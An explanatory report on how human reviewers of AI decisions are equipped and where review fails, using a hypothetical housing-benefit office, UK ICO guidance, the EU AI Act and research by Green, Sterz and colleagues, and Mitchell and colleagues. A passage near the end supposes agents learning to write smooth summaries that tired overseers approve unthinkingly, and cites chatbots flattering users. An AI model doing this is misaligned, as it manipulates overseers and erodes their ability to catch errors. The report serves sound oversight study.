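# What a Human Reviewer of AI Decisions Needs: Responsibility, Context, Authority and Feedback

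## How human review of AI outputs works

In human review of AI outputs, a person examines what an AI system has produced and decides whether it should take effect. Organisations use it where a wrong output can do serious harm, such as in benefit claims, credit applications, recruitment and medical diagnosis. *Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act requires that high-risk systems allow people to oversee them effectively while they are in use. In its draft guidance *What is ADM?* (2026), the United Kingdom's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), treats a decision as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved.

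Human review of AI outputs is usually called having "a human in the loop". A blogger at the University of Kent objects, in *Is a Human in the Loop Enough?*, that the phrase doesn't specify what this human can see, decide or change. Those details are easier to specify for a particular office.

### One decision, from the file to the rent

A hypothetical housing-support office helps low-income tenants pay their rent. Its AI system drafts 500 decisions a week, 50 of which are wrong. Each draft cites documents from a tenant's file, applies the eligibility rules to them and proposes an outcome, which may be to stop a payment. One reviewer sees all the drafts, or about 100 a day over a five-day week, of which about ten are wrong. Nothing on the screen shows which ones.

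One of the wrong draft decisions concerns a tenant who normally earns £1,600 a month. The office stops support above £1,900. Her March payslip shows £2,100 because her employer has paid her £500 of overdue overtime. The system treats £2,100 as her new monthly income, compares it with the limit and drafts a decision to stop her payment, citing the payslip and the income rule. The draft goes into the reviewer's queue and has not yet affected the tenant.

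If the reviewer accepts the draft, it becomes the office's decision. The office sends a letter, the payment system cancels the next transfer, and the tenant has to pay the rent without it. If the outcome is right but a detail is wrong, such as the date a payment ends, the reviewer can change the draft. Here the outcome is wrong, so the reviewer should reject the draft, which stops it from taking effect. A caseworker can then decide the case afresh. If the reviewer instead replaces the system's decision with "payment continues", the rejection is an override. If the rules don't make clear whether overdue overtime counts as income, the reviewer can escalate the case to someone with more authority or expertise.

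Real workflows do not always offer all four choices. The University of Kent post describes a hypothetical system that sorts student enquiries and shows staff a summary with three options: approve, edit or refer. It raises the question of whether staff could also reject the recommendation, pause the process or reverse an action already taken. Reversal matters a good deal to the tenant, but she may already have missed her rent by the time the office restores a payment it stopped by mistake.

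Whether the reviewer rejects the draft depends heavily on what is on the screen. A reviewer who sees only the draft will find its reasoning consistent, because £2,100 is more than £1,900 and so the payment stops. The mistake is visible only on the payslip, in the line for overdue overtime. By the time the case reaches the reviewer, the system has already selected the relevant facts and proposed one course of action as the default.

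Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it, can arise here. A reviewer might notice the overtime line on the payslip and still approve the draft, assuming the system had allowed for it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, explains in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that people defer to a system's apparent expertise, especially when it performs hard calculations or works on specialised data that they feel unqualified to question. The EDPS adds that a decision is effectively automated when a person accepts an output mainly because an automated system produced it. Approval fatigue, the loss of scrutiny that comes with repeated requests for approval, is a separate problem. It can lead even a reviewer who distrusts the system to stop opening payslips.

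### In the loop and on the loop

The housing reviewer is a human in the loop, meaning that the AI system's output takes effect only after that person makes a decision. A human on the loop watches the system run and can step in, but its outputs take effect without that person's approval. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) compares the first to a gate and the second to a switch. Its causal test is whether an output would take effect if the person contributed nothing.

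Having a human in the loop and having one on the loop can involve the same screen and the same member of staff, but the two arrangements fail differently when the reviewer is absent. If the housing reviewer is ill for a week with a human in the loop, all 500 drafts wait, and so do the tenants whose new claims are among them. If the office had instead set up the system so that drafts take effect every Friday evening unless the reviewer stops them, the reviewer would be on the loop, and all 500 decisions would go out that week, including the 50 wrong ones.

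On a widely used scale of automation, as Baum and Laux note, a system that acts if a human approves sits just one step below a system that gives the human a limited time to veto. They argue that the human's role changes in kind between those steps, because the first system can't act without the human, while the second acts unless the human stops it. A compulsory sign-off still holds the system back however routine it has become, so a person can be fully in the loop while clicking "approve" 500 times a week and checking nothing.

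The timing of review also matters, particularly for people on the loop. Someone who watches decisions as they happen can stop one before it takes effect, but someone who reads the logs at the end of each week can only improve future decisions, which is too late to help a tenant whose payment stopped on Monday. Baum and Laux add the case of a person who sets limits in advance and revises them after seeing the results. For example, that person might bar the system from drafting a decision to stop a payment when the only evidence is a single payslip.

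Writers define "oversight" differently. Baum and Laux reserve the word for people on the loop who are prepared and equipped to intervene effectively. The EDPS uses it for the active involvement of at least one person who monitors a system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene if necessary, and it gives most weight to intervention before an output takes effect. The housing reviewer's daily work fits the EDPS's definition. Baum and Laux would treat that work as part of making the decision and oversight as a separate role, even if the same person held both.

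### The reviewer, the system owner and the two organisations

A reviewer examines an individual output and accepts, changes, rejects or escalates it. The reviewer did not build the system and usually did not choose it. Under *Article 3* of the AI Act, the provider is the person or body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system under its own authority. In the example, the software company is the provider and the housing-support office is the deployer. An office that built a system for its own use could be both.

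Another role within the deployer is the system owner, the named person or unit with the power and duty to change, restrict or stop the AI system. This role matters a great deal once errors repeat. The term is common in computer systems management. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in its guide *RMF Resources for New System Owners* (2026), lists the typical duties, including procuring, modifying, operating and disposing of a system, deciding who has access to it, and ensuring it runs with the controls the organisation has selected. NIST wrote the list with security and privacy risks in mind and leaves each organisation to set its own version.

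In the housing office, the system owner might be the head of payments, who has much more power than the reviewer. The reviewer can keep the overtime mistake from reaching tenants one case at a time. The system owner can have the provider correct how the system reads payslips, or bar the system from drafting income-based stops until that is fixed.

An office may not have a system owner, and the AI Act does not define the term. Article 26 requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to monitor how the system operates. These duties fall on the deployer as an organisation, and the deployer decides which of its staff will act on what the reviewer finds.

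### Review as one control among several

A control is any measure that prevents, detects or corrects a failure, and human review is one example. The overtime mistake shows what some other controls do and where each falls short.

Before launch, the office could test the system on old files for which it already knows the right answers. This would reveal the mistake before any tenant was at risk, but only if the files included payslips with overdue pay. The office could also limit the system's access. If the system can write drafts but cannot send instructions to the payment system, it cannot stop anyone's money on its own, even if it misreads a payslip.

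Automated checks apply rules to each draft without human involvement. One such check could hold any draft in which the income differs sharply from what the tenant declared. In a very similar example from the EDPS, a welfare-eligibility system should alert a human operator when income records conflict with declared income, and hand over the case where necessary. The EDPS also warns organisations not to assume that a system will do this, since many systems have no explicit mechanism for handing over cases they cannot handle.

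Logs and appeals are mostly useful after the decision. If the office logs the documents, the rule and the approval behind each decision, it can find other tenants affected by the same mistake. *Article 26* requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep the automatically generated logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. An appeal brings in the tenant, who knows most about the overtime, but only if she knows she can appeal and has the time and confidence to do it.

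Unlike most of these controls, human review can catch something about a single case that nobody thought to write a rule for. It also has limits that the other controls must make up for. In its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), the EDPS calls human oversight "one important control" but says it is not a "silver bullet" and should not replace fixing a system that is fundamentally flawed or unreliable. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, likewise treat oversight as a safety layer within broader risk management, because it cannot address every risk. Similarly, *Article 14* of the AI Act directs human oversight in particular at risks that persist despite the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems.

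Even a good reviewer needs other controls around the review. Suppose the housing reviewer rejects 40 of the 50 wrong drafts each week, which is a catch rate (the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer rejects) of 80%. Ten wrong decisions a week still reach tenants. If an automated check removed 20 of the wrong drafts before they entered the queue, the reviewer would face 30 and, at the same catch rate, miss six. The real gain might be smaller, because a check built on simple rules will tend to remove the obvious mistakes, and the remaining 30 may be the hardest for a person to spot.

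### What the reviewer needs, and three views of the result

Four things must be in place for review to change outcomes. The reviewer needs a defined responsibility, so that the reviewer and the office both know which errors the reviewer must look for and which decisions the reviewer makes. The reviewer also needs enough context to judge, which in the tenant's case means the payslip and the rule as well as the system's summary of them. The reviewer needs the authority to refuse a draft, both formally and in practice. Finally, refusals must reach the system owner, so that the owner repairs the system after a run of rejected overtime cases.

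The EDPS checklist has an item for each of these. The items cover whether the organisation has defined, communicated and documented the operators' tasks, whether staff can trace every decision to its underlying grounds, whether the task description explicitly mentions that operators can override the system, and whether the organisation records and analyses all overrides. The EDPS offers the list to help EU institutions assess themselves. An office could tick all four items and still have a reviewer who misses most of the errors, because the items describe the arrangements around the reviewer and do not measure how many errors the reviewer catches.

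People disagree about how much such a reviewer can achieve. Some think that a reviewer with the right information, enough time and real power to decide differently can protect the people affected by the decisions. Others think that human review cannot do what laws and organisations expect of it, because reviewers rely too much on automated suggestions and lose attention over long queues, and because people cannot check some systems. Still others think that "review" covers several distinct jobs, and that it works only when an organisation gives each reviewer one of these jobs and equips them for it.

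## The view that a properly equipped reviewer is a real safeguard

Suppose the housing reviewer approves the draft that stops the tenant's payment. Perhaps the screen showed only the system's summary, the reviewer's manager disliked rejections, and nobody had explained how the system handles overdue pay. People who regard a properly equipped reviewer as a real safeguard tend to blame these conditions rather than a general human weakness at checking a computer's work. They think review fails because organisations put reviewers in a bad position, and that the remedy is to specify a better one.

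On this view, the poor record of human review doesn't show that properly equipped reviewers would also fail. Reviewers who approve most of the wrong outputs when they see only a risk score might do much better with the whole file. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) find the research mixed. They cite studies in which people relied too heavily on automated outputs, studies in which people overrode accurate ones, and studies in which operators spotted a system's errors. They warn against dismissing human oversight before anyone has settled what makes it effective.

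The view could easily become impossible to refute. If its supporters explain every failure by saying that the reviewer lacked something, no failure can count against review itself. They therefore need to state in advance what a reviewer must have, in terms an outsider can check.

### The UK regulator's five criteria

One such list is in the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a chapter of the draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM) that the regulator published on 31 March 2026. The UK GDPR is the country's main data protection law. For human involvement to be meaningful, according to the ICO, a person should:

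- review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have discretion and authority to alter the decision;
- have enough training and expertise to know how the system works, what its results mean and where it can go wrong; and
- weigh the relevant data behind the decision.

The housing office could give a reviewer the ability to influence a decision without the authority to alter it, or the reverse. The wrong draft would go through if the software had a "reject" button that office policy reserved for managers, or if the policy gave the reviewer full authority but the software offered only "approve" and "edit".

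The ICO's earlier advice went further on authority than the five criteria, which do not mention penalties. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), the ICO said reviewers should be able to override an output and be confident that nobody will penalise them for it. The ICO also recommended training reviewers in healthy scepticism and giving them a sense of how often the system could be wrong. In the housing office, the system is wrong in one draft in ten, so a reviewer who reviews 100 drafts in a day without rejecting any has good reason to check them again.

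For the tenant, the most important criterion is that the reviewer considers the relevant data, because her overtime appears only on her payslip. A reviewer whose screen shows only "monthly income: £2,100" cannot meet it. The ICO also warns that profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour, is often so complex that reviewers struggle to explain or challenge the result.

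The ICO's example of meaningful involvement is less demanding than the list. An employer's clocking-in system flags that someone has been late a set number of times, and an HR manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning. The ICO does not say whether the manager asked the employee for a reason, or how often managers in that firm decide against a warning. Elsewhere in the chapter it says involvement must be active and "not just a token gesture", but an employer could read the example as approving a fairly routine sign-off.

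The five criteria determine which rules apply to a decision, but they do not oblige anyone to employ a reviewer. If an organisation takes a decision with legal or similarly significant effects without meaningful human involvement, it must provide safeguards by giving people information about the decision, letting them make representations, arranging human intervention and letting them contest the outcome. The ICO names housing support as an example of a decision with such effects. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* quotes the ICO's description of the new law as "a right of challenge with safeguards" in place of a prohibition with exceptions. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use special category data, such as health information. An organisation whose reviewer meets the five criteria avoids these automated decision-making rules, so it has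 a reason to describe its reviewer generously.

### Every case, and before the decision applies

The ICO expects the reviewer to apply the criteria every time they make a decision about someone, and it rejects ad hoc spot checks. If the housing office reviewed a random 50 of its 500 weekly drafts, the sample would include only about five of the week's 50 wrong drafts. Even if the reviewer caught all of those, about 45 wrong decisions would still reach tenants.

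The ICO's objection would hold even if the system rarely made a mistake. The office could use spot checks to estimate how often the system errs, but nobody would have looked at the other 450 drafts, so those decisions would have no meaningful human involvement and the tenants would be entitled to the safeguards.

This rule conflicts with some promising ways to save a reviewer's attention. Sterz and colleagues suggest that a tool could preselect the outputs a person needs to review. In recruitment, for example, it could set aside applicants whom the AI system had obviously evaluated fairly, leaving far fewer for the reviewer. They also describe conformal prediction, in which the system proposes a set of answers that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability. The system acts on its own if the set has only one answer, and a person chooses if there are several. On certain tasks,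 people and systems together decided more accurately when the person could choose only from that set.

If the housing office adopted either method, its reviewer would have more time for the difficult files. But under the ICO's approach, every tenant whose draft skipped the reviewer would receive a solely automated decision. The office might still prefer that arrangement and provide the safeguards. The ICO's rule protects each person's claim to have a human take part in decisions about them, which is a different aim from minimizing mistakes overall.

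The ICO requires human involvement to come before the organisation applies the decision, while the reviewer can still change it. In one of its examples, a bank's algorithm sets customers' credit limits in real time, and staff look at a case only if the customer challenges it. This review comes too late to count. Entering data for the system to process doesn't count either, and neither does designing the system, because designers finish their work long before anyone knows which people it will affect.

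With a human on the loop, every housing draft that took effect unopened would be a solely automated decision. Requiring sign-off prevents this only if the reviewer reads the drafts before approving them. Organisations should also record how the reviewer was involved, which would make unread approvals easier to detect.

### Where the guidance and the statutory code stand

The guidance was still a draft in mid-November 2026. The ICO closed its consultation on 29 May. The ICO's *Technology* page, which lists guidance in preparation, gives winter 2026 for the final version, whereas an earlier ICO list gave spring. On 13 November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising issued under the regulator's new name, the Information Commission's Office, still referred to its guidance on AI and automated decision-making as forthcoming. According to the ICO's *Automated decision-making,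 including profiling* (2026), the regulator will withdraw the previous guidance only when it has finalised the update.

Regulations that came into force on 12 May 2026 require the regulator to write a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decision-making. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in its briefing *UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026), does not expect the code to take effect until 2027. The firm expects it to carry more weight than guidance, because courts would have to take it into account in relevant cases and the regulator would have to have regard to it when enforcing the law.

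The wording may change before then, but the ICO has kept to its position that a human presence isn't enough. According to Hunton's *UK ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Expectations for AI-Enabled Online Advertising*, the November report explains that meaningful oversight takes more than reading an advertising campaign's results afterwards, and that a decision with some human involvement may still fall under the rules on solely automated decisions. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently, and the ICO's recruitment research found that some employers didn't realise their decisions were probably solely automated.

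### What the EU AI Act requires

Under the UK rules, a decision falls outside the automated decision-making provisions if its reviewer meets the criteria. Having a reviewer does not by itself take a system out of the high-risk category under the EU's AI Act, because human oversight is one of the duties for high-risk systems.

The Act classes some sensitive uses as high-risk, including access to essential services. Mondaq's *Who Bears Responsibility For AI In Arbitration?* quotes the exemption for listed systems that pose no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The housing system selects the facts and proposes the outcome, so it influences the decision even though a person signs it.

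The European Commission published draft guidelines on this classification on 19 May 2026, with examples of systems that should and should not count as high-risk. It extended the consultation to 23 July, the day sixteen arbitration bodies wrote to warn that the draft could place duties on the wrong actors and obscure who is accountable for decisions that people make with AI.

For high-risk systems, the Act divides the work of equipping the reviewer between the provider and the deployer. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively and so prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As Sterz and colleagues set out, overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, monitor its operation, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard,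 override or reverse an output, and to halt the system with a stop button or similar means.

In an EU version of the housing office, the software company might meet these requirements by warning that the system misreads irregular pay, showing which rule produced each draft, and supplying a working "reject" button. It might not have to do all of this, because the Act requires the measures only "as appropriate and proportionate". Sterz and colleagues find the list loosely organised, with a very concrete requirement for a stop button alongside a vague one for understanding. European standards bodies are supposed to supply the detail, but courts will have to decide whether a particular arrangement is effective.

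They also point out that the list in Article 14 covers the system's output but not its input. That gap matters a great deal to the tenant, whose draft is easy to interpret but still wrong. The reviewer needs to inspect the payslip that went into it. The ICO's criterion on relevant data covers this more directly than Article 14.

Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. In the housing office, competence would include knowing the eligibility rules, and training would cover this system and its weaknesses. The software company can build a "reject" button, but only the office can give the reviewer the authority to press it without asking a manager. Support is the vaguest of the four, but it could reasonably include enough time per file and a colleague to consult about overdue overtime.

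Under the UK rules, by contrast, Arnold & Porter stress that the organisation that uses the output to make a decision about someone is responsible, whoever built the tool. A UK housing office that bought software with no way to reject a draft could not shift responsibility for that failing to the vendor.

None of these duties under the AI Act applies yet. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* reports that the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026, moved the start date for the listed high-risk uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* notes that the core requirements have not changed.

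Systems already in service before those dates come under the high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. According to Mondaq, it is unclear whether the delay also applies to public authorities that operate high-risk systems. A private housing charity in the EU could therefore keep using an old system past December 2027 without any duty to its reviewer under Article 26(2), as long as the design did not change significantly.

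### Four conditions for an effective reviewer

Legislators and regulators have listed useful measures for oversight. Sterz and colleagues, who come from psychology, law, philosophy and computer science, start instead from its purpose, which they take to be reducing risk. They argue that a person can reliably reduce risk only under four conditions.

- **Causal power.** The person can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that does nothing is only a "pseudo-option", and so is a rejection that everyone ignores.
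- **Epistemic access.** The person knows enough about the situation, including which risks are present and which action would reduce them. They don't need perfect knowledge.
- **Self-control.** The person can choose any of the available actions and carry it out. Exhaustion can take this away. So can a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders, such as watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles in which almost nothing happens.
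- **Fitting intentions.** The person wants to reduce the risks and gives proper weight to other people's interests. A housing reviewer whose bonus depended on clearing the queue might know that a draft was wrong, be free to reject it, and approve it anyway.

On this account, a person is morally responsible if they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control. An effective reviewer is therefore a morally responsible one with fitting intentions. If the office keeps payslips off the screen, the reviewer lacks the knowledge needed to be morally responsible for missing the overtime. Sterz and colleagues caution that legal responsibility can follow different rules.

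The conditions help explain why a review went wrong. Sterz and colleagues connect them to sixteen factors in the system's design, the person and the workplace, some of which can either help or hinder oversight. A duty to justify decisions, for example, may make a reviewer more attentive. But if the housing reviewer must write a report after every rejection and nothing after an approval, approving is easier. Automation bias is especially likely when a system usually performs well, and if nothing bad happens for long enough, people may slip into what psychologists call "learned carelessness".

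One possible remedy is for the reviewer to reach a view before seeing the system's answer. In the housing office, the reviewer would read the payslip and work out the tenant's normal income before opening the draft. This should make the £2,100 figure less persuasive, but it would take up much of the time the office bought the system to save.

The account is less useful for predicting whether a review will work. Sterz and colleagues consider a person's knowledge sufficient if it is enough to achieve the relevant objectives. By that standard, if an alert, well-meaning reviewer with the power to reject a wrong draft misses the error, the reviewer must have known too little. That may be true, but the office could learn it only after the mistake. Sterz and colleagues defend the vagueness by arguing that a person in charge of a factory robot needs different things from a person in charge of a university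 admissions tool. But they don't say how much effectiveness is enough in a given setting, and an office needs to know that before it relies on its reviewer.

### What the lists leave out

Sterz and colleagues match their conditions to the provisions of the AI Act, and the ICO's criteria fit the same scheme reasonably well.

| Condition | ICO draft | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26(2) |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Ability to influence the outcome; authority to alter it; review before the decision applies | Power to override an output or stop the system; authority |
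| Epistemic access | Training; regard to the relevant data | Understanding of the system and its output; competence and training |
| Self-control | Active involvement | Awareness of automation bias; freedom to disregard an output |
| Fitting intentions | No direct equivalent | No direct equivalent |

The legal texts are strongest on power and knowledge, which an inspector can check from the software, the job description and the training records. They are weaker on self-control, because no UK criterion limits how many drafts a reviewer handles in a day, and a reviewer who knows about automation bias may still not resist it. Intentions are even harder to legislate for, although Sterz and colleagues note that the AI Act's large penalties encourage compliance.

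The four conditions describe the reviewer but don't settle which cases the reviewer sees. A reviewer who examined 50 of the 500 housing drafts could satisfy all four conditions while the other 450 went out unread. Sterz and colleagues also count reversing a faulty decision later as oversight, whereas the ICO wants the person involved before the decision applies.

The most serious omission from all of these lists is a duty to act when a reviewer keeps rejecting the same kind of output. Sterz and colleagues come close when they suggest that someone overseeing a university admissions tool might override its recommendations and forward possible issues to the provider, but they don't say what the provider must then do. They also place monitoring a system's performance outside human oversight. The ICO's records of human involvement could reveal a pattern if someone looked for one. The AI Act deals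 with monitoring and serious incidents in separate provisions.

Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) describes the ICO's call for evidence of 8 October on AI agents, systems that complete tasks and use tools with little supervision. The ICO suggests that organisations register each agent to an owner and give it a set purpose and permissions. This might help reviewers, who would at least have someone to tell about a recurring fault.

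Suppose ten of the 50 wrong housing drafts each week repeat the overtime mistake, and the reviewer rejects eight of them. After ten weeks the reviewer has rejected 80 drafts for the same reason, and 20 tenants have wrongly lost a payment. The office could have met all five of the ICO's criteria throughout, and none of them would have required anyone to correct how the system reads a payslip.

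## The view that human review cannot carry the weight placed on it

A supporter of review could conclude from those ten weeks of overtime mistakes that the housing office needs a better link between the reviewer and the head of payments. Sceptics think the office went wrong earlier, when it treated having a reviewer as reason enough to use a system that gets one decision in ten wrong.

### Green's case against oversight requirements

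In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2021) examines 41 such policies and sorts them by what they require of people. Some restrict decisions that a system makes alone, as Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation does. Some emphasise that staff may depart from a system's advice, and others require human input to be meaningful.

Green then compares these requirements with research on how people use algorithmic advice, and concludes that people cannot do the oversight the policies call for. An agency can get round a restriction on solely automated decisions by adding a person who does very little. Staff with full discretion often follow bad advice and sometimes reject good advice. Requiring meaningful input sets a higher standard, but Green finds little evidence that the usual ways of meeting it, such as explaining the system's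 outputs, make people good at spotting its errors. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes him on the practical problem that overseers have many cases to review and a tight schedule.

Much of the research available to Green concerned people who saw a prediction or a risk score. The housing reviewer has more to check, since the draft that would stop the tenant's payment is written in fluent prose and cites documents, including her payslip. It is uncertain whether this helps, because later studies of generative AI have found that people take fluent writing, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy.

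Green's other main claim is that oversight requirements legitimise flawed systems. One of his examples is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which a man challenged his sentence because the judge had seen a risk score from COMPAS, a commercial tool whose maker kept its workings secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges keep using the scores, with written warnings about their limits but no changes to the tool, partly because the judge still had discretion over the sentence. Green also discusses the Detroit police, who defended facial recognition by saying that staff check the software's matches. In January 2020, Detroit officers arrested an innocent man, Robert Williams, after a false match.

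The same thing could easily happen in the housing office. Its trustees ask whether the software is accurate enough to decide who loses help with their rent. It plainly isn't, but the head of payments tells them a person checks every draft, and they approve the purchase without asking how many errors that person catches. The vendor can later point out that the office made the final decision, and the office can blame the reviewer.

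This claim is harder to prove than the first. In the Wisconsin and Detroit cases, officials defended a contested tool by citing human judgement, but nobody knows whether they would have given the tool up without that defence. The claim also depends on the first, because if reviewers caught nearly every error, the trustees would be right to feel reassured.

Green proposes moving the main check from the individual reviewer to the institution, in two stages. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency must justify using one for the decision at all and provide empirical evidence that any human oversight it proposes will work. The public then reviews this justification through a democratic process, and the agency can go ahead only with approval.

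Under this proposal the housing office would have to test its reviewer before launch, perhaps on old files with known errors, and publish the result. If the reviewer caught only half the errors, the office could not count on review to make the system safe. The test would take time and money that a small office may not have, and a public body could still approve a bad system. Green is also writing about government, and a private landlord using the same software has no obvious equivalent of democratic approval. Still, his proposal addresses whether the office should use the system at all, which the regulators' lists of criteria leave open.

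### What an attentive reviewer still cannot do

Green's evidence is about how people behave. Other limits come from the reviewer's position in the process and would apply even to someone who never tired and caught every error on the screen.

The housing reviewer compares each draft with one tenant's file, but some faults show up only when someone compares the drafts with each other. When a tenant's pay varies, the office's rules might allow the system to use either the latest payslip or an average of several. Suppose it uses the average for 80% of permanent employees but only 40% of agency workers, who then lose support more often after one good month. Because the rules allow both methods, the reviewer could approve every draft correctly and never learn of the difference. An analyst who sorted a few months of decisions by type of employment could find it in an afternoon.

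The reviewer also sees only what reaches the queue. A tenant whose wages fall may be due more support, but if the system doesn't register the fall, it drafts nothing, so the reviewer has nothing to reject. She stays underpaid even if the reviewer catches every error in the queue. Green describes a related human failing, the omission error, in which people don't act because the system didn't prompt them to. He adds that an algorithm draws attention to whatever it highlights, so even with the whole file open, the reviewer may look at the £2,100 total and miss the overtime line. The office could add a random sample of untouched files to the queue, but someone would have to think of doing this and find the time for it.

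By the time a draft does arrive, the system has already framed the choice. The reviewer has to decide whether to stop a payment, when the useful question was what the tenant normally earns. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, analyse this using the oracle machine, a concept from the theory of computation. An oracle machine pauses its calculation to put a question to an outside source, then carries on with the answer. If the source is a person, what matters is how many questions the person gets and whether the answers can change the result. They distinguish three arrangements:

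- **Trivial monitoring.** The person can stop the output but cannot otherwise affect it.
- **Endpoint action.** The machine does its work and hands over once, and the person's answer becomes the output.
- **Involved interaction.** The machine and the person pass the work back and forth, with no limit fixed in advance on the number of exchanges.

Under this scheme, the reviewer would be a trivial monitor if the housing screen offered only "approve" and "reject", even though no draft could take effect without them. Because the reviewer can substitute a different decision, the review is an endpoint action. In an involved interaction, the system would stop at the unusual payslip and ask whether the extra £500 was likely to recur. The reviewer would then answer a direct question about the overtime instead of having to spot it in a finished decision.

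Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction because it gives people more chances to find and fix problems before the final output. They accept that it makes the process less predictable, and they see a trade-off between making a system explainable and making clear who is responsible. They argue from what each arrangement makes possible and don't measure how many errors people catch under each. For the housing office, 500 exchanges a week would take much longer than 500 approvals.

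Finally, the reviewer can correct an output without correcting its cause, as with the overtime drafts that kept coming back for ten weeks. Green argues that the agency should fix a faulty algorithm or stop using it, rather than rely on staff to keep overriding it.

An office can work around each of these limits, but usually by giving the work to someone other than the reviewer. The analyst looks for patterns, the system owner changes the software, and the provider redesigns the questions. The limits are therefore a strong reason not to rely on review alone, but a much weaker reason to go without a reviewer.

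### Whether overseeing agents wears people down

This report has so far assumed that the reviewer is as capable in the tenth month as in the first. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that this is unrealistic for people who oversee AI agents. They describe the problem as "oversight degrades the overseer".

This view starts from the reviewer's workload. The person using an agent is often also its overseer, and must do their own task while approving actions, following a plan of many steps and anticipating what could go wrong. The agent produces reasoning, tool calls and intermediate results faster than anyone can read them, and its repeated requests lead to approval fatigue. The person also does less of the underlying work, and so gradually loses the knowledge needed to recognise a bad step.

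An AI agent in the housing office might request payslips from employers, update tenants' records and schedule payments, asking a reviewer for approval along the way. On Monday the reviewer approves a change to a tenant's recorded income. On Thursday the agent proposes to stop her payment, and the updated record supports this. If Monday's change was wrong, the reviewer would have to remember approving it and question that decision to catch the mistake.

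Mitchell and colleagues add that careless approvals could create a feedback loop. Developers often use people's approvals to train and evaluate systems. If tired overseers approve whatever reads smoothly, training on those approvals could produce agents that write confident, simplified summaries, which are even easier to approve without thinking.

The argument goes back to industrial control rooms. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, looked at process plants where machines handled normal running and an operator took over when something went wrong. Skills fade without use, so an operator who has only watched for months may handle the controls like a beginner. Yet the operator takes over when the plant is behaving oddly and running it takes more skill than usual. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often and learn how a process behaves by acting on it and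 seeing what happens. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on operators who had learned the work by hand, and that later generations would lack those skills.

Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic controls can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it is beyond control. And if a company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has little basis for judging which decisions to accept, which Bainbridge calls "an impossible task". Nearly thirty years later, Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012), in *The ironies of automation... still going strong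 at 30?*, used case studies from three fields to identify where such ironies persisted.

Only part of this applies to the housing office. The vigilance experiments involved rare events, while the reviewer faces about ten wrong drafts a day. The experiments would become more relevant if the software improved to one mistake a week. The point about skill already applies. A reviewer who spent years as a caseworker has seen overdue overtime many times, but a successor who has only ever reviewed drafts may not know what that line on the payslip means.

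There is little direct evidence on human review of agents. The main study, *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), is based on interviews with 17 experienced developers about how they oversee software agents. The developers found agent-written code hard to review, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that it was correct. According to Mitchell and colleagues, whose paper shares an author with the study, developers also took an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do, and felt distant from the code they had to check. Mitchell and colleagues also cite some self-reports, including a blog post and an anonymous Reddit post, and a workshop study of engineers using coding assistants.

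These sources give good reason to think that people take shortcuts when they oversee agents. They can't show that overseeing agents makes people worse at it over time, because interviews and self-reports do not measure skill before and after. For lasting decline, Mitchell and colleagues rely on research into other kinds of AI and older automation: an observational study in several medical centres on whether endoscopists lose skill after using AI in colonoscopies, early findings of reduced brain connectivity in people who write essays with a language model, and research on boredom among people supervising several drones. The analogy is plausible, since in each case people hand over work that they must still be able to judge. The feedback loop is more speculative. Mitchell and colleagues extend it from findings about chatbots that flatter their users and present it as a potential risk.

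The interviews also contain some evidence against this view. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers set limits on agents in advance, planned the work with them and watched them as they ran, rather than only checking their outputs. This suggests that people can adapt to agents, as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions for a person to authorise, and that agents are improving too fast for people to keep up. That explains why adapting may be hard, but the developers had at least begun to do it.

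### How far the replies succeed

Defenders of review can accept much of this and still argue that a flawed check prevents harm. If the housing reviewer catches 40 of the 50 wrong drafts, 40 tenants a week avoid a wrong decision. Green himself cites child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many of an algorithm's mistaken risk scores. This is a good reply to the claim that reviewers achieve nothing, provided that reviewers don't also override too many correct drafts.

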